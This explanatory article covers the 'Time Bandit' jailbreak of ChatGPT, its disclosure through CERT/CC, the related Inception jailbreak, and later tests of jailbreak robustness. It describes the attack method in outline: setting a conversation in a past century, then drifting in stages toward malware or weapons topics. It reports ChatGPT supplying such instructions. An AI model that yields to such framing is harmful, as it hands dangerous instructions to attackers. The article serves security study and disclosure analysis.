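# David Kuszmar and the "Time Bandit" ChatGPT jailbreak: the flaw, its disclosure and the lessons

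## What Kuszmar found: how confusion about the date weakened ChatGPT's safeguards

Time Bandit is a jailbreak that David Kuszmar found in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in November 2024. When a conversation was set in the past, ChatGPT gave instructions it normally refused to give, including instructions for malware. The German technology site heise online, in its report *ChatGPT*, called Kuszmar a freelance AI security researcher. His blog's entry in the directory of the publishing platform Ghost, *Research, Analysis, and Opinions on AI and LLMs*, credits him with finding three other vulnerabilities, including the Inception jailbreak, and with expertise in AI interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs.

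ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. On its own, the model might continue a request for a poison recipe as readily as one for soup. So OpenAI adds safeguards by training the model further to refuse dangerous requests and by using filters to remove dangerous content. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets past these safeguards. According to *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks* in Communications of the ACM, typical results include swearing, the release of personal information and instructions for illegal acts.

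The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and withdrew from ChatGPT in February 2026. ChatGPT Search, which OpenAI launched at the end of October 2024, let the chatbot search the web and use the results in its answers.

Researchers who find a flaw in a product often practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately and publishing after it has had time to respond. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University can act as a go-between by passing reports to makers. Reporters, makers and coordinators handle each case on CERT/CC's online platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). CERT/CC's public notices of flaws are called vulnerability notes, and its note on Time Bandit is VU#733789, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). Many companies also run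 bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope. OpenAI opened one in April 2023 but left jailbreaks out of scope, as SC Media noted in *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics*.

### A model without a clock

A trained language model is a fixed set of numbers. When somebody sends a message, software uses those numbers and the text of the whole conversation to calculate a probability for each possible next word fragment. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. The calculation itself doesn't refer to the year, so the same model given the same text would produce the same probabilities in 2024 and in 2034.

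The model has no clock and must rely on evidence about the date, some of it poor. Its training text stops at some point, so training gives it only a rough and already outdated idea of the date. The developer can write today's date into the system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's words. A model with tools can also run code that reads the computer's clock, or search the web, and the result is added to the conversation as text.

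But the user's words are text too. The date in the system prompt is one short line, while a long exchange about the French Revolution may run to thousands of words, nearly all of which point to another century. Markers separate the developer's text from the user's, and training gives the developer's text more weight, but not absolute priority. No part of the system stores the year as a fixed fact that the model must check everything else against.

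Kuszmar came across the problem by chance while doing interpretability research. "I was working on something else entirely", he told the security news site BleepingComputer, in an interview that Digitpatrox's *Time Bandit ChatGPT jailbreak bypasses safeguards on sensitive topics* reproduces. Interpretability research exists because, as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written, nobody knows precisely why a generative model produces some words rather than others. Researchers inside a laboratory can look for the reasons in the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output. OpenAI has never released GPT-4o's weights, so an outsider like Kuszmar had to work from what the model wrote, which limits what his finding can establish about how the model works internally.

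Kuszmar noticed what he called "temporal confusion" and probed further. He concluded that the model was "completely unable to ascertain its current temporal context" unless it ran code to check the time. He said its information about the date came entirely from the prompt, so it would have little or no defence against an attack that confused it about the date.

The claim about the prompt is true of language models in general and would have surprised few people who build them. The claim about defence is new, and it needs more argument than Kuszmar gave in the interview. A model could be wrong about the year by two centuries and still refuse to explain how to make a weapon. A mistake about the date becomes a safety problem only if the model's refusals somehow depend on the period in which it places the conversation.

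Kuszmar also told BleepingComputer that the observation tied into a hypothesis he had about "emergent intelligence and awareness". "Emergent" here broadly means that such properties might arise in a model without anyone designing them into it. He did not explain the hypothesis there, and the flaw does not depend on it. A program without any awareness can give too much weight to a historical setting and too little to a line with today's date. CERT/CC reproduced the jailbreak and described it without referring to minds, so readers who think the hypothesis is wrong or too vague to test have no reason to doubt the finding because of it.

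### Why a historical setting looked harmless

BleepingComputer divided Time Bandit into two weaknesses. In timeline confusion, the model cannot tell whether a conversation is set in the past or the present. Procedural ambiguity is wording that makes it unclear how the model's rules apply to a request.

Timeline confusion probably weakens safeguards because of how a model learns to refuse. Broadly, safety training gives the model examples of requests to refuse and requests to answer, and the model generalises from both rather than following a list of forbidden facts. The vast majority of questions about the past are ones it should answer, such as a pupil asking how armies supplied themselves with gunpowder or a novelist asking what a Victorian chemist kept on the shelf. The answers are usually old, general knowledge available in any library. A past setting is therefore decent evidence that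 a request is harmless, and a model that ignored this evidence would be useless for history homework. OpenAI alluded to this trade-off in its statement on Time Bandit, which mentioned making its models more robust while also "maintaining the models' usefulness and task performance".

Time Bandit got ChatGPT to use modern knowledge in a conversation set in the past. SC Media described ChatGPT answering as though to someone from, say, the 1700s while drawing on modern subjects such as computer programming and nuclear weapons. If GPT-4o had kept consistently to 1789, it would have had nothing to offer on malware, and if it had kept consistently to 2024, it should have refused. The danger arose when the model mixed the two periods, applying the leniency suited to a history question while answering with modern information.

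Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion had already reported in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) that refusal training carries over poorly to requests about the past. Andriushchenko (2025) later used the study in a talk to illustrate how brittle guardrails are. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), a paper that compares AI safety training with cybersecurity, gives similar examples of requests in other languages and in base64, a scheme for writing data as plain characters. In each case the request is just as dangerous and only its form changes. The paper also points out that a developer who blocks one such form has no guarantee that others do not remain, which applies to Time Bandit as well.

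Procedural ambiguity is harder to define, partly because the published accounts use "procedural" in different ways. BleepingComputer uses the phrase to mean ambiguity about the rules. A model may have learned not to help anyone write malware, but it is less clear how that rule applies when the question concerns an imaginary person in a century without computers. The wording allows the model to interpret the rule as not applying. CERT/CC also used the phrase "procedural ambiguity", without defining it, but wrote separately that the prompts "must be procedural", meaning that they move in stages from historical detail towards the forbidden subject. Time Bandit apparently used both vague wording and this gradual approach.

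A filter that reads one message at a time can miss a conversation that moves gradually toward a dangerous subject. If it blocks only messages that score above some danger threshold, each step can stay below that threshold. A late message may also be a short follow-up to a subject raised several turns earlier, and on its own it contains almost nothing for the filter to catch. Checking the whole conversation helps but takes more computation, and many paragraphs of genuine historical material can still make the danger harder to detect.

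Unlike such a filter, the model processes the whole conversation, but drift can weaken its refusals for another reason. Its earlier answers become part of the text it continues, and after it has answered several questions on a subject without refusing, another answer is more likely to follow than a refusal.

Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), an essay mainly about a related attack in which hostile text overrides a model's instructions, compares this kind of manipulation to a con. Successful scams are often slow because the con artist needs time to wear down the victim's judgment of the situation. People do fall for them, but a drive-through worker asked to hand over the money in the till by someone with a camera crew and a story about filming a commercial will usually sense that something is off and reconsider. The mention of a programmer in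 1789 should have been a similar warning sign, but GPT-4o continued with the request.

### The tests on ChatGPT and Gemini

CERT/CC replicated the jailbreak in two ways. In the direct method, the testers established the historical setting through their own messages, without logging in. In the other, they used Search, so that material from the web helped establish the period before they turned the conversation to illicit subjects. This method required an account because Search did.

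Because the direct route required no login, it left OpenAI with no account to suspend or review. CERT/CC warned that a motivated attacker could use the flaw to produce phishing emails and malware at scale, with ChatGPT as a proxy to hide the activity. Its note records no case of anyone having done so.

A machine-readable version of the note, which CERT/CC reissued in July 2026, lists the two routes as separate vulnerabilities. Both entries describe a conversation that starts with a historical period and then turns to illicit information within that period, but neither mentions confusion about the date.

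CERT/CC had more success with settings in the 1800s and 1900s than in other periods, but did not explain why. One guess is that those centuries are recent enough for questions about chemistry or machinery to sound natural, and that the training data includes a lot of text about them. Computers and malware also existed in some decades of the 1900s, so a request about them need not contradict the setting. Earlier settings could also work, as in BleepingComputer's best-known demonstration, which used the eighteenth century.

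During CERT/CC's tests, ChatGPT several times in a row removed the tester's message with a notice that it violated usage policies, then answered it anyway. Two safeguards were probably acting separately, so that a filter removed the message from the screen but did not stop the model, which had already received the text, from replying.

In those runs the filter had flagged the request, so drift may explain why the model answered, but it cannot explain why the answer still reached the user. That looks more like a fault in how OpenAI connected the parts of the system. The result also seems to conflict with another passage of the same note, in which CERT/CC wrote that ChatGPT detects and removes prompts when they fail to keep to the established period. On that account, prompts that keep to the period should not be removed. Perhaps the testers' prompts sometimes strayed from it, or perhaps OpenAI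 changed the filter between tests. BleepingComputer counted the deletion of prompts among the partial mitigations it saw in late January 2025. CERT/CC did not date its individual tests, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

In BleepingComputer's demonstration, ChatGPT wrote malware instructions, with code, for a fictional programmer in 1789. The site did not report whether the code worked. In further tests, BleepingComputer and Kuszmar obtained sensitive information on nuclear topics and on making weapons, but the article does not mention any specialist checking the answers. Language models can produce confident technical instructions that are wrong. The tests therefore show that the safeguards failed, but it is uncertain how much an attacker would have gained.

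Kuszmar also tried the method on Google's Gemini. According to BleepingComputer, it got past the safeguards there only to a limited degree, and he could not get as much detail as ChatGPT had given. This is some evidence that the weakness was not unique to OpenAI. The article doesn't give the version of Gemini or the number of attempts, so the result is weak evidence of how the two products compared.

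None of the testers published a success rate or a sample size. CERT/CC wrote "several times in a row" and "more successful" but gave no counts. SC Media cited a report by the company Pillar Security, which found that about 20 per cent of jailbreak attempts against language models in general succeeded, and that attacks took 42 seconds and five interactions on average. These figures cover many methods, and the most popular were simple single-step ones, so they are no guide to a jailbreak that works by gradual conversation.

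Such gaps are common when a flaw first comes out. A conference tutorial on language model security (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2025) described a pattern in which individuals find a flaw and share a bare proof of concept with the people closest to them, and papers with fuller demonstrations follow weeks or months later. A proof of concept is enough to show that a flaw exists, and the evidence for Time Bandit is good in that respect, since Kuszmar, BleepingComputer and CERT/CC all got the jailbreak to work. Their published accounts don't show how reliably it worked for an ordinary user or how much the choice of century changed the odds.

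### Was the date really the cause?

According to Kuszmar, the model lost track of the date, and this weakened its safeguards. He and the other testers observed only that ChatGPT gave answers it should have refused in conversations that had a historical setting and moved gradually towards a forbidden subject. Causes other than confusion about the date could have produced the same result.

One other explanation is role-play. One opening that worked, according to CERT/CC, was to tell ChatGPT to pretend it was helping the user during a historical event, which it could do without being confused about the date. If GPT-4o relaxed its refusals for fiction in general, a historical setting was only one of many that could have worked. Drift alone might also explain most of the effect, whatever the opening messages were about. Or the model may have treated talk about the past as harmless, as the 2024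 study would suggest, without being wrong about the current date.

These explanations predict different results. If confusion about the date was the cause, clearly reminding ChatGPT of the real date mid-conversation should have restored its refusals, and an equally gradual conversation set in the present should have failed to bypass the safeguards. If role-play was the cause, a fictional setting with no date should have worked about as well. Such tests are not difficult to run, but Kuszmar, CERT/CC and BleepingComputer published none. OpenAI could have examined the model's internals, but it did not explain the fault in the statement it gave them.

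The best evidence for Kuszmar's explanation is CERT/CC's remark that ChatGPT caught prompts which strayed from the established period. This suggests that the period mattered, but the remark is about the wording of prompts. SC Media turned it into a claim about the state of the model, writing that the safeguards return if GPT-4o "reverts to recognizing current time period". CERT/CC could not observe what the model recognised, and a filter that reacts to modern subjects in modern wording would have produced the same result.

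The jailbreak also worked when ChatGPT used Search to retrieve web pages about a historical event. Such pages generally give the event's date, so ignorance of dates doesn't easily explain the result. More likely, the model had the relevant dates in its text but failed to determine which period should govern its answer. If so, putting today's date into every prompt would not have established which period applied to a request, and Time Bandit would probably still have worked some of the time.

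## How the report reached OpenAI and the public

At most six and a half weeks passed between Kuszmar's discovery and the day CERT/CC notified OpenAI, and another 45 days passed before the public heard of the jailbreak. His actions before CERT/CC took the case are known from only one interview, in a BleepingComputer article that Digitpatrox reposted. SC Media and heise online published shorter versions, but both relied on BleepingComputer, so they add little confirmation.

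| Date | Event | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Kuszmar finds the jailbreak and soon contacts OpenAI | Kuszmar, through BleepingComputer and heise online |
| November to December 2024, exact dates unpublished | He declines to report through Bugcrowd and tries CISA, the FBI and other agencies | Kuszmar, through BleepingComputer |
| December 2024 | BleepingComputer contacts OpenAI, gets no reply and sends Kuszmar to VINCE | BleepingComputer |
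| 16 December 2024 | CERT/CC notifies OpenAI | CERT/CC |
| 29 January 2025 | BleepingComputer finds that the jailbreak still works | BleepingComputer; SC Media puts this on the morning of 30 January |
| 30 January 2025 | CERT/CC publishes VU#733789 and BleepingComputer runs its article | CERT/CC, SC Media |
| 27 July 2026 | CERT/CC reissues the machine-readable note | CERT/CC |

### The attempts that failed

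Kuszmar first tried to report the flaw to OpenAI. According to BleepingComputer, he could not reach anyone there to disclose it to and was referred to Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties and receives reports for other firms. He decided not to file a report there because he felt that the flaw, and the kind of information it could draw out of ChatGPT, were too sensitive to give to a third party.

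BleepingComputer does not say whether he was referred by an employee, an automatic reply or a page on OpenAI's website. heise online treats the referral as the company's response and concludes that OpenAI "apparently ignored" the problem for a long time. That goes further than the evidence, because it may be that nobody at OpenAI had read a description of the flaw. In that case, the company had sent a stranger to its standard form, which is a poor way to receive a warning about weapons instructions but is different from dismissing one.

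Kuszmar may also have had a direct route to OpenAI that would have met his objection. A 2025 version of OpenAI's contact file for security researchers lists Bugcrowd first, then an e-mail address and a key for encrypting messages so that only OpenAI can read them. It is unclear whether the file included the address and key in November 2024, or whether this was the address Kuszmar tried.

He then approached the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, as well as the FBI and other agencies that BleepingComputer does not name. BleepingComputer wrote that he did not receive help. Heise online made the stronger claim that the authorities "showed no interest". It is unclear from the published accounts whether the agencies never replied, passed his message to the wrong office or told him that a chatbot's behaviour was outside their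 remit.

None of the three articles includes a comment from CISA or the FBI, or any mention of a request for one. In its statement, OpenAI thanked Kuszmar for disclosing his findings but did not mention his earlier attempts. His account of those attempts is therefore uncontradicted, but it can be checked only against BleepingComputer's own experience with OpenAI.

He told BleepingComputer, "For weeks, it felt like I was physically being crushed to death." He said he hurt all over and felt an overwhelming urge to make somebody with the power to act look at the evidence. His distress explains why he kept going from office to office, but it is weaker evidence of how dangerous the flaw was, since he was judging that largely from ChatGPT's unverified answers.

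In December BleepingComputer contacted OpenAI on his behalf and got no response either. This is the best support for Kuszmar's story, because the site was describing its own experience, and a news organisation asking about a security flaw would normally expect an answer. But if BleepingComputer first wrote in December, and CERT/CC notified OpenAI on the 16th, the site waited at most about two weeks before sending Kuszmar elsewhere.

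BleepingComputer referred Kuszmar to VINCE, and CERT/CC succeeded in contacting OpenAI. By then BleepingComputer had tested the jailbreak and acted as Kuszmar's go-between, so it was involved in the story it would publish. There is no sign that this distorted its article, but the fullest account of OpenAI's silence comes from BleepingComputer, which, like Kuszmar, had received no answer from the company.

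### Why CERT/CC and not Bugcrowd?

Kuszmar refused to use Bugcrowd because it was a third party, so it's odd that he then reported the flaw to CERT/CC, which is also a third party. BleepingComputer gives no explanation from him.

Confidentiality alone doesn't justify the choice. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows staff to share a report before publication with anyone they trust who can contribute to a solution, including outside experts, CERT/CC's sponsors, operators of critical infrastructure and even makers whose products do not have the flaw. Kuszmar also couldn't easily have held back the sensitive part. Someone reporting a jailbreak can leave out the dangerous answers, but the coordinator needs the method to reproduce the jailbreak, and anyone who has the method can get the answers.

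There are better reasons to report to CERT/CC. OpenAI's programme on Bugcrowd excluded jailbreaks, so OpenAI might well not have acted on a report there. CERT/CC does not work for the maker and publishes on its own schedule. If the maker never replies, CERT/CC sends a reminder and then publishes anyway, whereas a bounty can let the company decide whether to publish. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that the bounties OpenAI and Anthropic now run for weapons-related jailbreaks forbid outside disclosure without express consent.

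These are good reasons to prefer CERT/CC, but Kuszmar gave a different reason for refusing Bugcrowd. The simplest explanation is probably that he had run out of alternatives. In November he could still hope to reach OpenAI directly, without involving anyone else. By the time he used VINCE, he had already told a news site enough for it to contact OpenAI on his behalf, and BleepingComputer at some point learned the method well enough to test it. Showing the jailbreak to journalists is harder to reconcile with his original objection than showing it to CERT/CC, whose job is to handle such reports.

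Kuszmar said CISA had not helped him, although it funded the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which did. CERT/CC's note is marked "Sponsored by CISA", and the machine-readable version lists the issuing authority as "CERT/CC under DHS/CISA", where DHS is the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. A reply from CISA with a link to VINCE might have saved him weeks. BleepingComputer did not report that he got one, and says it made the referral itself.

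### The 45 days before publication

The period from 16 December 2024 to 30 January 2025 was exactly 45 days, the standard in CERT/CC's policy. Under the policy, the 45 days start with the initial report, but in CERT/CC's description of its process, they start with the first attempt to contact the maker. CERT/CC has not published the date Kuszmar filed his report, but the exact match suggests that it either counted from the date of contact or notified OpenAI the day he filed. Under CERT/CC's guidance, makers can ask to negotiate the publication date, but if OpenAI did so, it gained no extra time.

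The "Date Notified" of 16 December does not show when OpenAI replied. CERT/CC explains in its guide to the fields of a vulnerability note that this is normally the day it told the maker, but may instead be the day the maker first made contact or the earliest day the maker is known to have been aware of the flaw. OpenAI might have answered within hours or not until January.

CERT/CC publishes flaws after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. It argues in its policy that people will discover and reveal flaws anyway, often with working attack code, and that researchers without a responsible route to publication often feel forced to go public to put pressure on the maker. It also argues that a shorter deadline would be hard for a large organisation to meet and would not realistically help.

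OpenAI claims similar freedom when it reports flaws to others. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), issued eight months after the Time Bandit note, covers flaws that its staff or AI systems find in other companies' software. OpenAI does not commit to strict timelines in the policy, and it reserves the right to publish if a maker does not respond. By that standard, Kuszmar could have gone public in December 2024. He waited, and the public learned of the jailbreak only after OpenAI's full 45 days had passed.

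The standard period also gives some idea of how serious CERT/CC thought the flaw was. CERT/CC can decline a case on grounds of scope and severity, and its policy allows earlier publication when a threat is especially serious or attackers are already using the flaw. It accepted this case and kept to the standard schedule, so it seems to have considered the flaw worth coordinating but not an emergency. It gave no severity score because it stopped issuing scores when it introduced VINCE in May 2020. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), published three months after its Time Bandit note, describes Kuszmar's Inception jailbreak and one by another researcher as "of low severity on their own", but says that their effect on many companies' products raised the risk.

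That is far from Kuszmar's horror, though the two judgments don't strictly contradict each other. CERT/CC was comparing a jailbreak with the other flaws it handles, many of which let an attacker take over a machine, while Kuszmar was thinking of what a single person might do with the answers. CERT/CC's section on impact did list instructions for making weapons or drugs, but the large-scale harms it described were phishing and malware.

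In the note, which lists Christopher Cullen as its author, CERT/CC thanks "the reporter, Dave Kuszmar". It credits reporters unless they ask it not to. The note has no CVE number. These numbers identify software flaws in a public catalogue, and many security teams use them to track flaws. CERT/CC's policy is to obtain one for every eligible flaw it coordinates. Time Bandit may not have been eligible, but CERT/CC did not explain the omission.

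### "Mitigated", with status "Unknown"

In the "Solution" section of its page on the flaw, the CERT Coordination Center wrote that "OpenAI has mitigated this vulnerability" and quoted an OpenAI spokesperson. But further down the same page, it listed OpenAI's status as "Unknown" for both vulnerabilities and wrote, "We have not received a statement from the vendor."

The statement is probably missing for a procedural reason. CERT/CC's *For Vendors* tells vendors to enter their status and official statement themselves on the case's discussion page in VINCE. CERT/CC usually requires a signature or other proof of origin for text in that field. An OpenAI spokesperson may have e-mailed a statement to Cullen, who put it in the body of the note, while nobody at OpenAI entered it in VINCE.

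By its own definitions, CERT/CC should have listed OpenAI's status as "Affected" rather than "Unknown". CERT/CC's guide says that "Unknown" is the default and may mean that a maker has not replied or that staff have not yet processed the reply. But the guide also says that CERT/CC marks a maker "Affected" when it has strong evidence, such as first-hand knowledge, and CERT/CC had reproduced the jailbreak itself. The mitigation doesn't explain the label either, because issuing a fix does not change a maker's status.

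The note on Inception has the same gap. CERT/CC wrote that various makers had provided statements and altered their services, but it listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and X as "Unknown" with no statement. Only DeepSeek's entry had a statement, in which the company called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. So the blank entry on Time Bandit doesn't indicate that OpenAI was unusually evasive.

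The machine-readable version of CERT/CC's notice supports only "affected" and "not affected", and its list of products is empty. A company using software to check such notices for problems with its suppliers would get no match for OpenAI, even though the text names OpenAI repeatedly.

The OpenAI spokesperson's statement does not show whether the company had fixed anything. The spokesperson said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe, does not want people to misuse them and is "constantly working" to make them more robust, but did not mention Time Bandit, the date problem or any change to ChatGPT. CERT/CC and BleepingComputer received nearly the same text, except that OpenAI thanked "you" in the first copy and "the researcher" in the second. The claim of mitigation must therefore rest on something else, such as a private message from OpenAI or another round of tests, but CERT/CC cited neither.

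BleepingComputer tested the jailbreak within about a day of the note's publication. According to the Digitpatrox copy of its article, the jailbreak still worked "yesterday", which would be 29 January, with only some mitigations in place. SC Media wrote that it still worked "as of Thursday morning", the 30th, so BleepingComputer may have changed its wording during the day. heise online reported that the jailbreak still worked if the attacker used a few small extra tricks, but this looks like a misreading of BleepingComputer's remark about mitigations.

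The two accounts can just about be reconciled, because mitigating a security flaw means making it harder to use or less harmful, not necessarily removing it. BleepingComputer allowed that OpenAI might have made changes it could not see. But the only mitigation BleepingComputer named was the deletion of prompts, and CERT/CC had seen ChatGPT delete a prompt and then answer it. If CERT/CC meant that mitigation, "mitigated" was a generous word, and a reader who saw it under "Solution" could easily have concluded that the problem was over. BleepingComputer's test was limited, but it is better evidence than CERT/CC's statement, which gave no basis.

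BleepingComputer also learned, evidently from OpenAI, that the company was still adding improvements against this jailbreak and others but could not commit to a date for a full fix. That may have been an honest answer, because OpenAI would have had to change how GPT-4o responded to an open-ended range of conversations about the past, and no single test could show that it had finished. With an ordinary software flaw, an engineer can often find the faulty lines, replace them and check that the attack no longer works.

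CERT/CC reissued the machine-readable note in July 2026 with links to BleepingComputer's article and to an essay by Kuszmar (2026), *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, which the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum had published two weeks earlier. The note still contained the sentence about mitigation, although BleepingComputer's article had reported that the jailbreak still worked. By then OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

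## Kuszmar's later findings and his case for slowing deployment

Five weeks after publishing the Time Bandit note, CERT/CC began notifying AI companies of Kuszmar's Inception jailbreak, which used fictional framing and worked on products from most of the large chatbot makers. On 25 April 2025, CERT/CC published a note, VU#667211, covering Inception and a second jailbreak that Jacob Liddle had reported. The note misspells Kuszmar's name as "Kuzsmar".

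### One wording, eight services

CERT/CC listed eight services as affected by Inception: ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek, Google's Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. Liddle's jailbreak affected all of them except Meta AI. Nearly identical wording worked on each service, which CERT/CC took as a sign of "a systemic weakness within many popular AI systems".

That seems a reasonable inference. The makers build their safeguards separately, so a shared coding error is unlikely. But they train their models on much the same web text and teach them to refuse in broadly similar ways, so the models could easily have the same weaknesses. The eight services were not eight independent tests, though, because Copilot ran largely on OpenAI's models. CERT/CC also gave no model versions or success rates, so Inception may have worked far better on some services than on others.

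Inception makes it more plausible that role-play, rather than confusion about the date, caused Time Bandit. CERT/CC's description of Inception mentions fiction but no dates or historical periods, and ChatGPT was among the affected systems. So fiction could apparently get past ChatGPT's safeguards without any confusion about the century. Confusion about the date may still have contributed to Time Bandit, since a model can have both weaknesses.

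CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X (under which it listed Grok) on 8 April. The first five companies had 50 days before publication, slightly more than the standard 45, while Meta had 38 and X had 17. CERT/CC did not explain the late notices. It may have struggled to find the right contact, or somebody may have tested Grok later than the other services. Giving X the full 45 days would have meant not telling users of the other services about the flaw until late May. Microsoft has no entry in the note, so it is unclear whether anyone notified it.

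DeepSeek's statement, dated 27 March, is the only one recorded in the note's entries. The company said the model had hallucinated, or made up, the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example, and that no real information had leaked. It therefore called Inception a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural flaw, and promised to keep improving the model's protections.

Most of DeepSeek's reply is about leaked settings, which the public note doesn't mention. The note is about dangerous instructions, and DeepSeek more or less conceded that its model could be jailbroken into giving them, since it called the problem a traditional jailbreak. CERT/CC still marked the company "Not Affected" by one of the two flaws, apparently Inception, even though the same note lists DeepSeek among the services Inception affected. The label probably came from DeepSeek, because makers enter their own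 status in VINCE.

DeepSeek had a point if it meant that Inception gave nobody access to its servers or data. But the word "traditional" is not very reassuring, because it implies that developers had known about this kind of weakness for some time and that their models still had it.

CERT/CC thought that the reach of these "low severity" jailbreaks raised the risk, possibly because a company that fixes its own product achieves little if an attacker can paste the same text into a competitor's.

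### The essay in IEEE Spectrum

The entry for Kuszmar's blog, Emergent Problems, in Ghost's directory also credits him with vulnerabilities called "1899" and "Severance". The entry does not describe them, and there seems to be no public account of either. The names are little help, because all four of his names for vulnerabilities closely match film or television series titles, so "1899" may have nothing to do with the year. Until somebody describes the two flaws, they add nothing to the evidence for his wider argument.

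Kuszmar made this case in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, an essay IEEE Spectrum published on 14 July 2026. According to a short summary on the technology site API Evangelist, he had found several systemic vulnerabilities that let him obtain dangerous instructions from nearly all major language models, revealing an industry-wide security problem. He called for slower deployment, more transparency from companies and large-scale safety research before society integrates these systems any further.

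The summary leaves open how long a slowdown should last, who would impose it and whether it would cover new models or only new uses of existing ones. The last question matters a great deal because someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one sufficiently capable model that can be jailbroken. Keeping chatbots out of more hospitals or banks would not stop that person, but delaying the release of more capable models might.

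### How widespread are jailbreaks?

The best evidence that the problem is industry-wide comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, often in partnership with their makers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reported that the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. "Universal" here means that the attack works across a range of malicious requests to one model. Answers obtained this way were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. No one established nearly as much about the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers under Time Bandit.

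The Institute's result does not show that one wording works across different makers' models, as CERT/CC found with Inception. But Michael Fire and Lior Rokach also came across a jailbreak that worked on several leading models, so the problem Kuszmar described was clearly not peculiar to his methods. They warned the developers and found the responses "underwhelming", Futurism reported.

The same Institute's tests provide the best evidence that safeguards can improve. It measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in two models released six months apart. The earlier model took 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The later one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

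Xander Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, attributed the gains mainly to targeted investment by companies, such as separate programs that check conversations for harmful content. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness, although some researchers had expected models to resist jailbreaks once they were clever enough to recognise them. Companies therefore cannot rely on building more capable models to improve their safeguards.

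The 40-fold figure may overstate the improvement on other subjects, because biological misuse is among the most heavily defended. Davies said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak on biology and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. The time needed to jailbreak recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Defenses against malware and phishing, the large-scale harms CERT/CC had worried about with Time Bandit, may have benefited much less from the investment.

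Hours of expert work are also a rough measure of safety. The figure may understate the progress, because Davies's team kept improving its methods, and its attacks from six months earlier might have taken even longer to break the second model. But only the person who discovers a jailbreak has to spend the seven hours, and anyone who gets it afterwards can use it until the maker blocks it. Davies thought the field was "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated attackers.

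Newer models have not changed that. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on malicious hacking requests. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from verifying the final version. In February 2026, the Institute had announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

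*GPT-5.6*, the safety document OpenAI published with its next model in July 2026, reports that the company spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics chip searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. The security company Penligent noted in its account of the document that the Institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing up to the launch. Some took only hours to find, although the testers had extensive access that ordinary users lack.

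FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, got a more encouraging result when it tested the same model against a weaker attacker. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it built a toolkit that automatically recombined known jailbreak techniques, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, and estimated the cost of finding one. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in every subject area for $58, and also found universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

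The two sets of results for GPT-5.6 are compatible. OpenAI seems to have made the model resistant to low-effort attacks that combine known techniques, but specialists with good access and a few hours could still jailbreak it. Kuszmar's claim about "nearly all major LLMs" therefore holds if it means that somebody can jailbreak almost any of them, but it looks out of date if it means that a lone outsider can do so with familiar techniques, since half the models in FAR.AI's small sample withstood them.

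### Would slowing deployment help?

Even if every model can be broken, the case for companies to slow releases also requires that jailbroken answers do serious harm and that delay reduces that harm more than other measures would. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the Institute's report was not meant to make policy recommendations.

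There is some evidence of potential harm. In one of the Institute's studies, people without a scientific background wrote plans for a laboratory procedure involving viruses. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those using leading AI models as for those using only the internet. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out safely in a laboratory, but the Institute also found that novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

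This gives Kuszmar a better argument than the number of jailbreaks alone. The malware that ChatGPT wrote for an imaginary programmer in 1789 may not have worked. The same failure in a much more capable model could be dangerous, and a more capable model does not necessarily have strong safeguards. A company that releases such a model before its safeguards match its capabilities takes a larger risk than OpenAI took with GPT-4o, even if the jailbreak is no easier to find.

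FAR.AI drew a different conclusion from its tests. It said that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack, and that other companies were already using defences against those attacks. It proposed a minimum standard that governments could, for example, require when they buy AI systems. If FAR.AI is right, a general slowdown would delay well-defended models along with the others, and would not by itself make companies with weaker defences invest in better ones.

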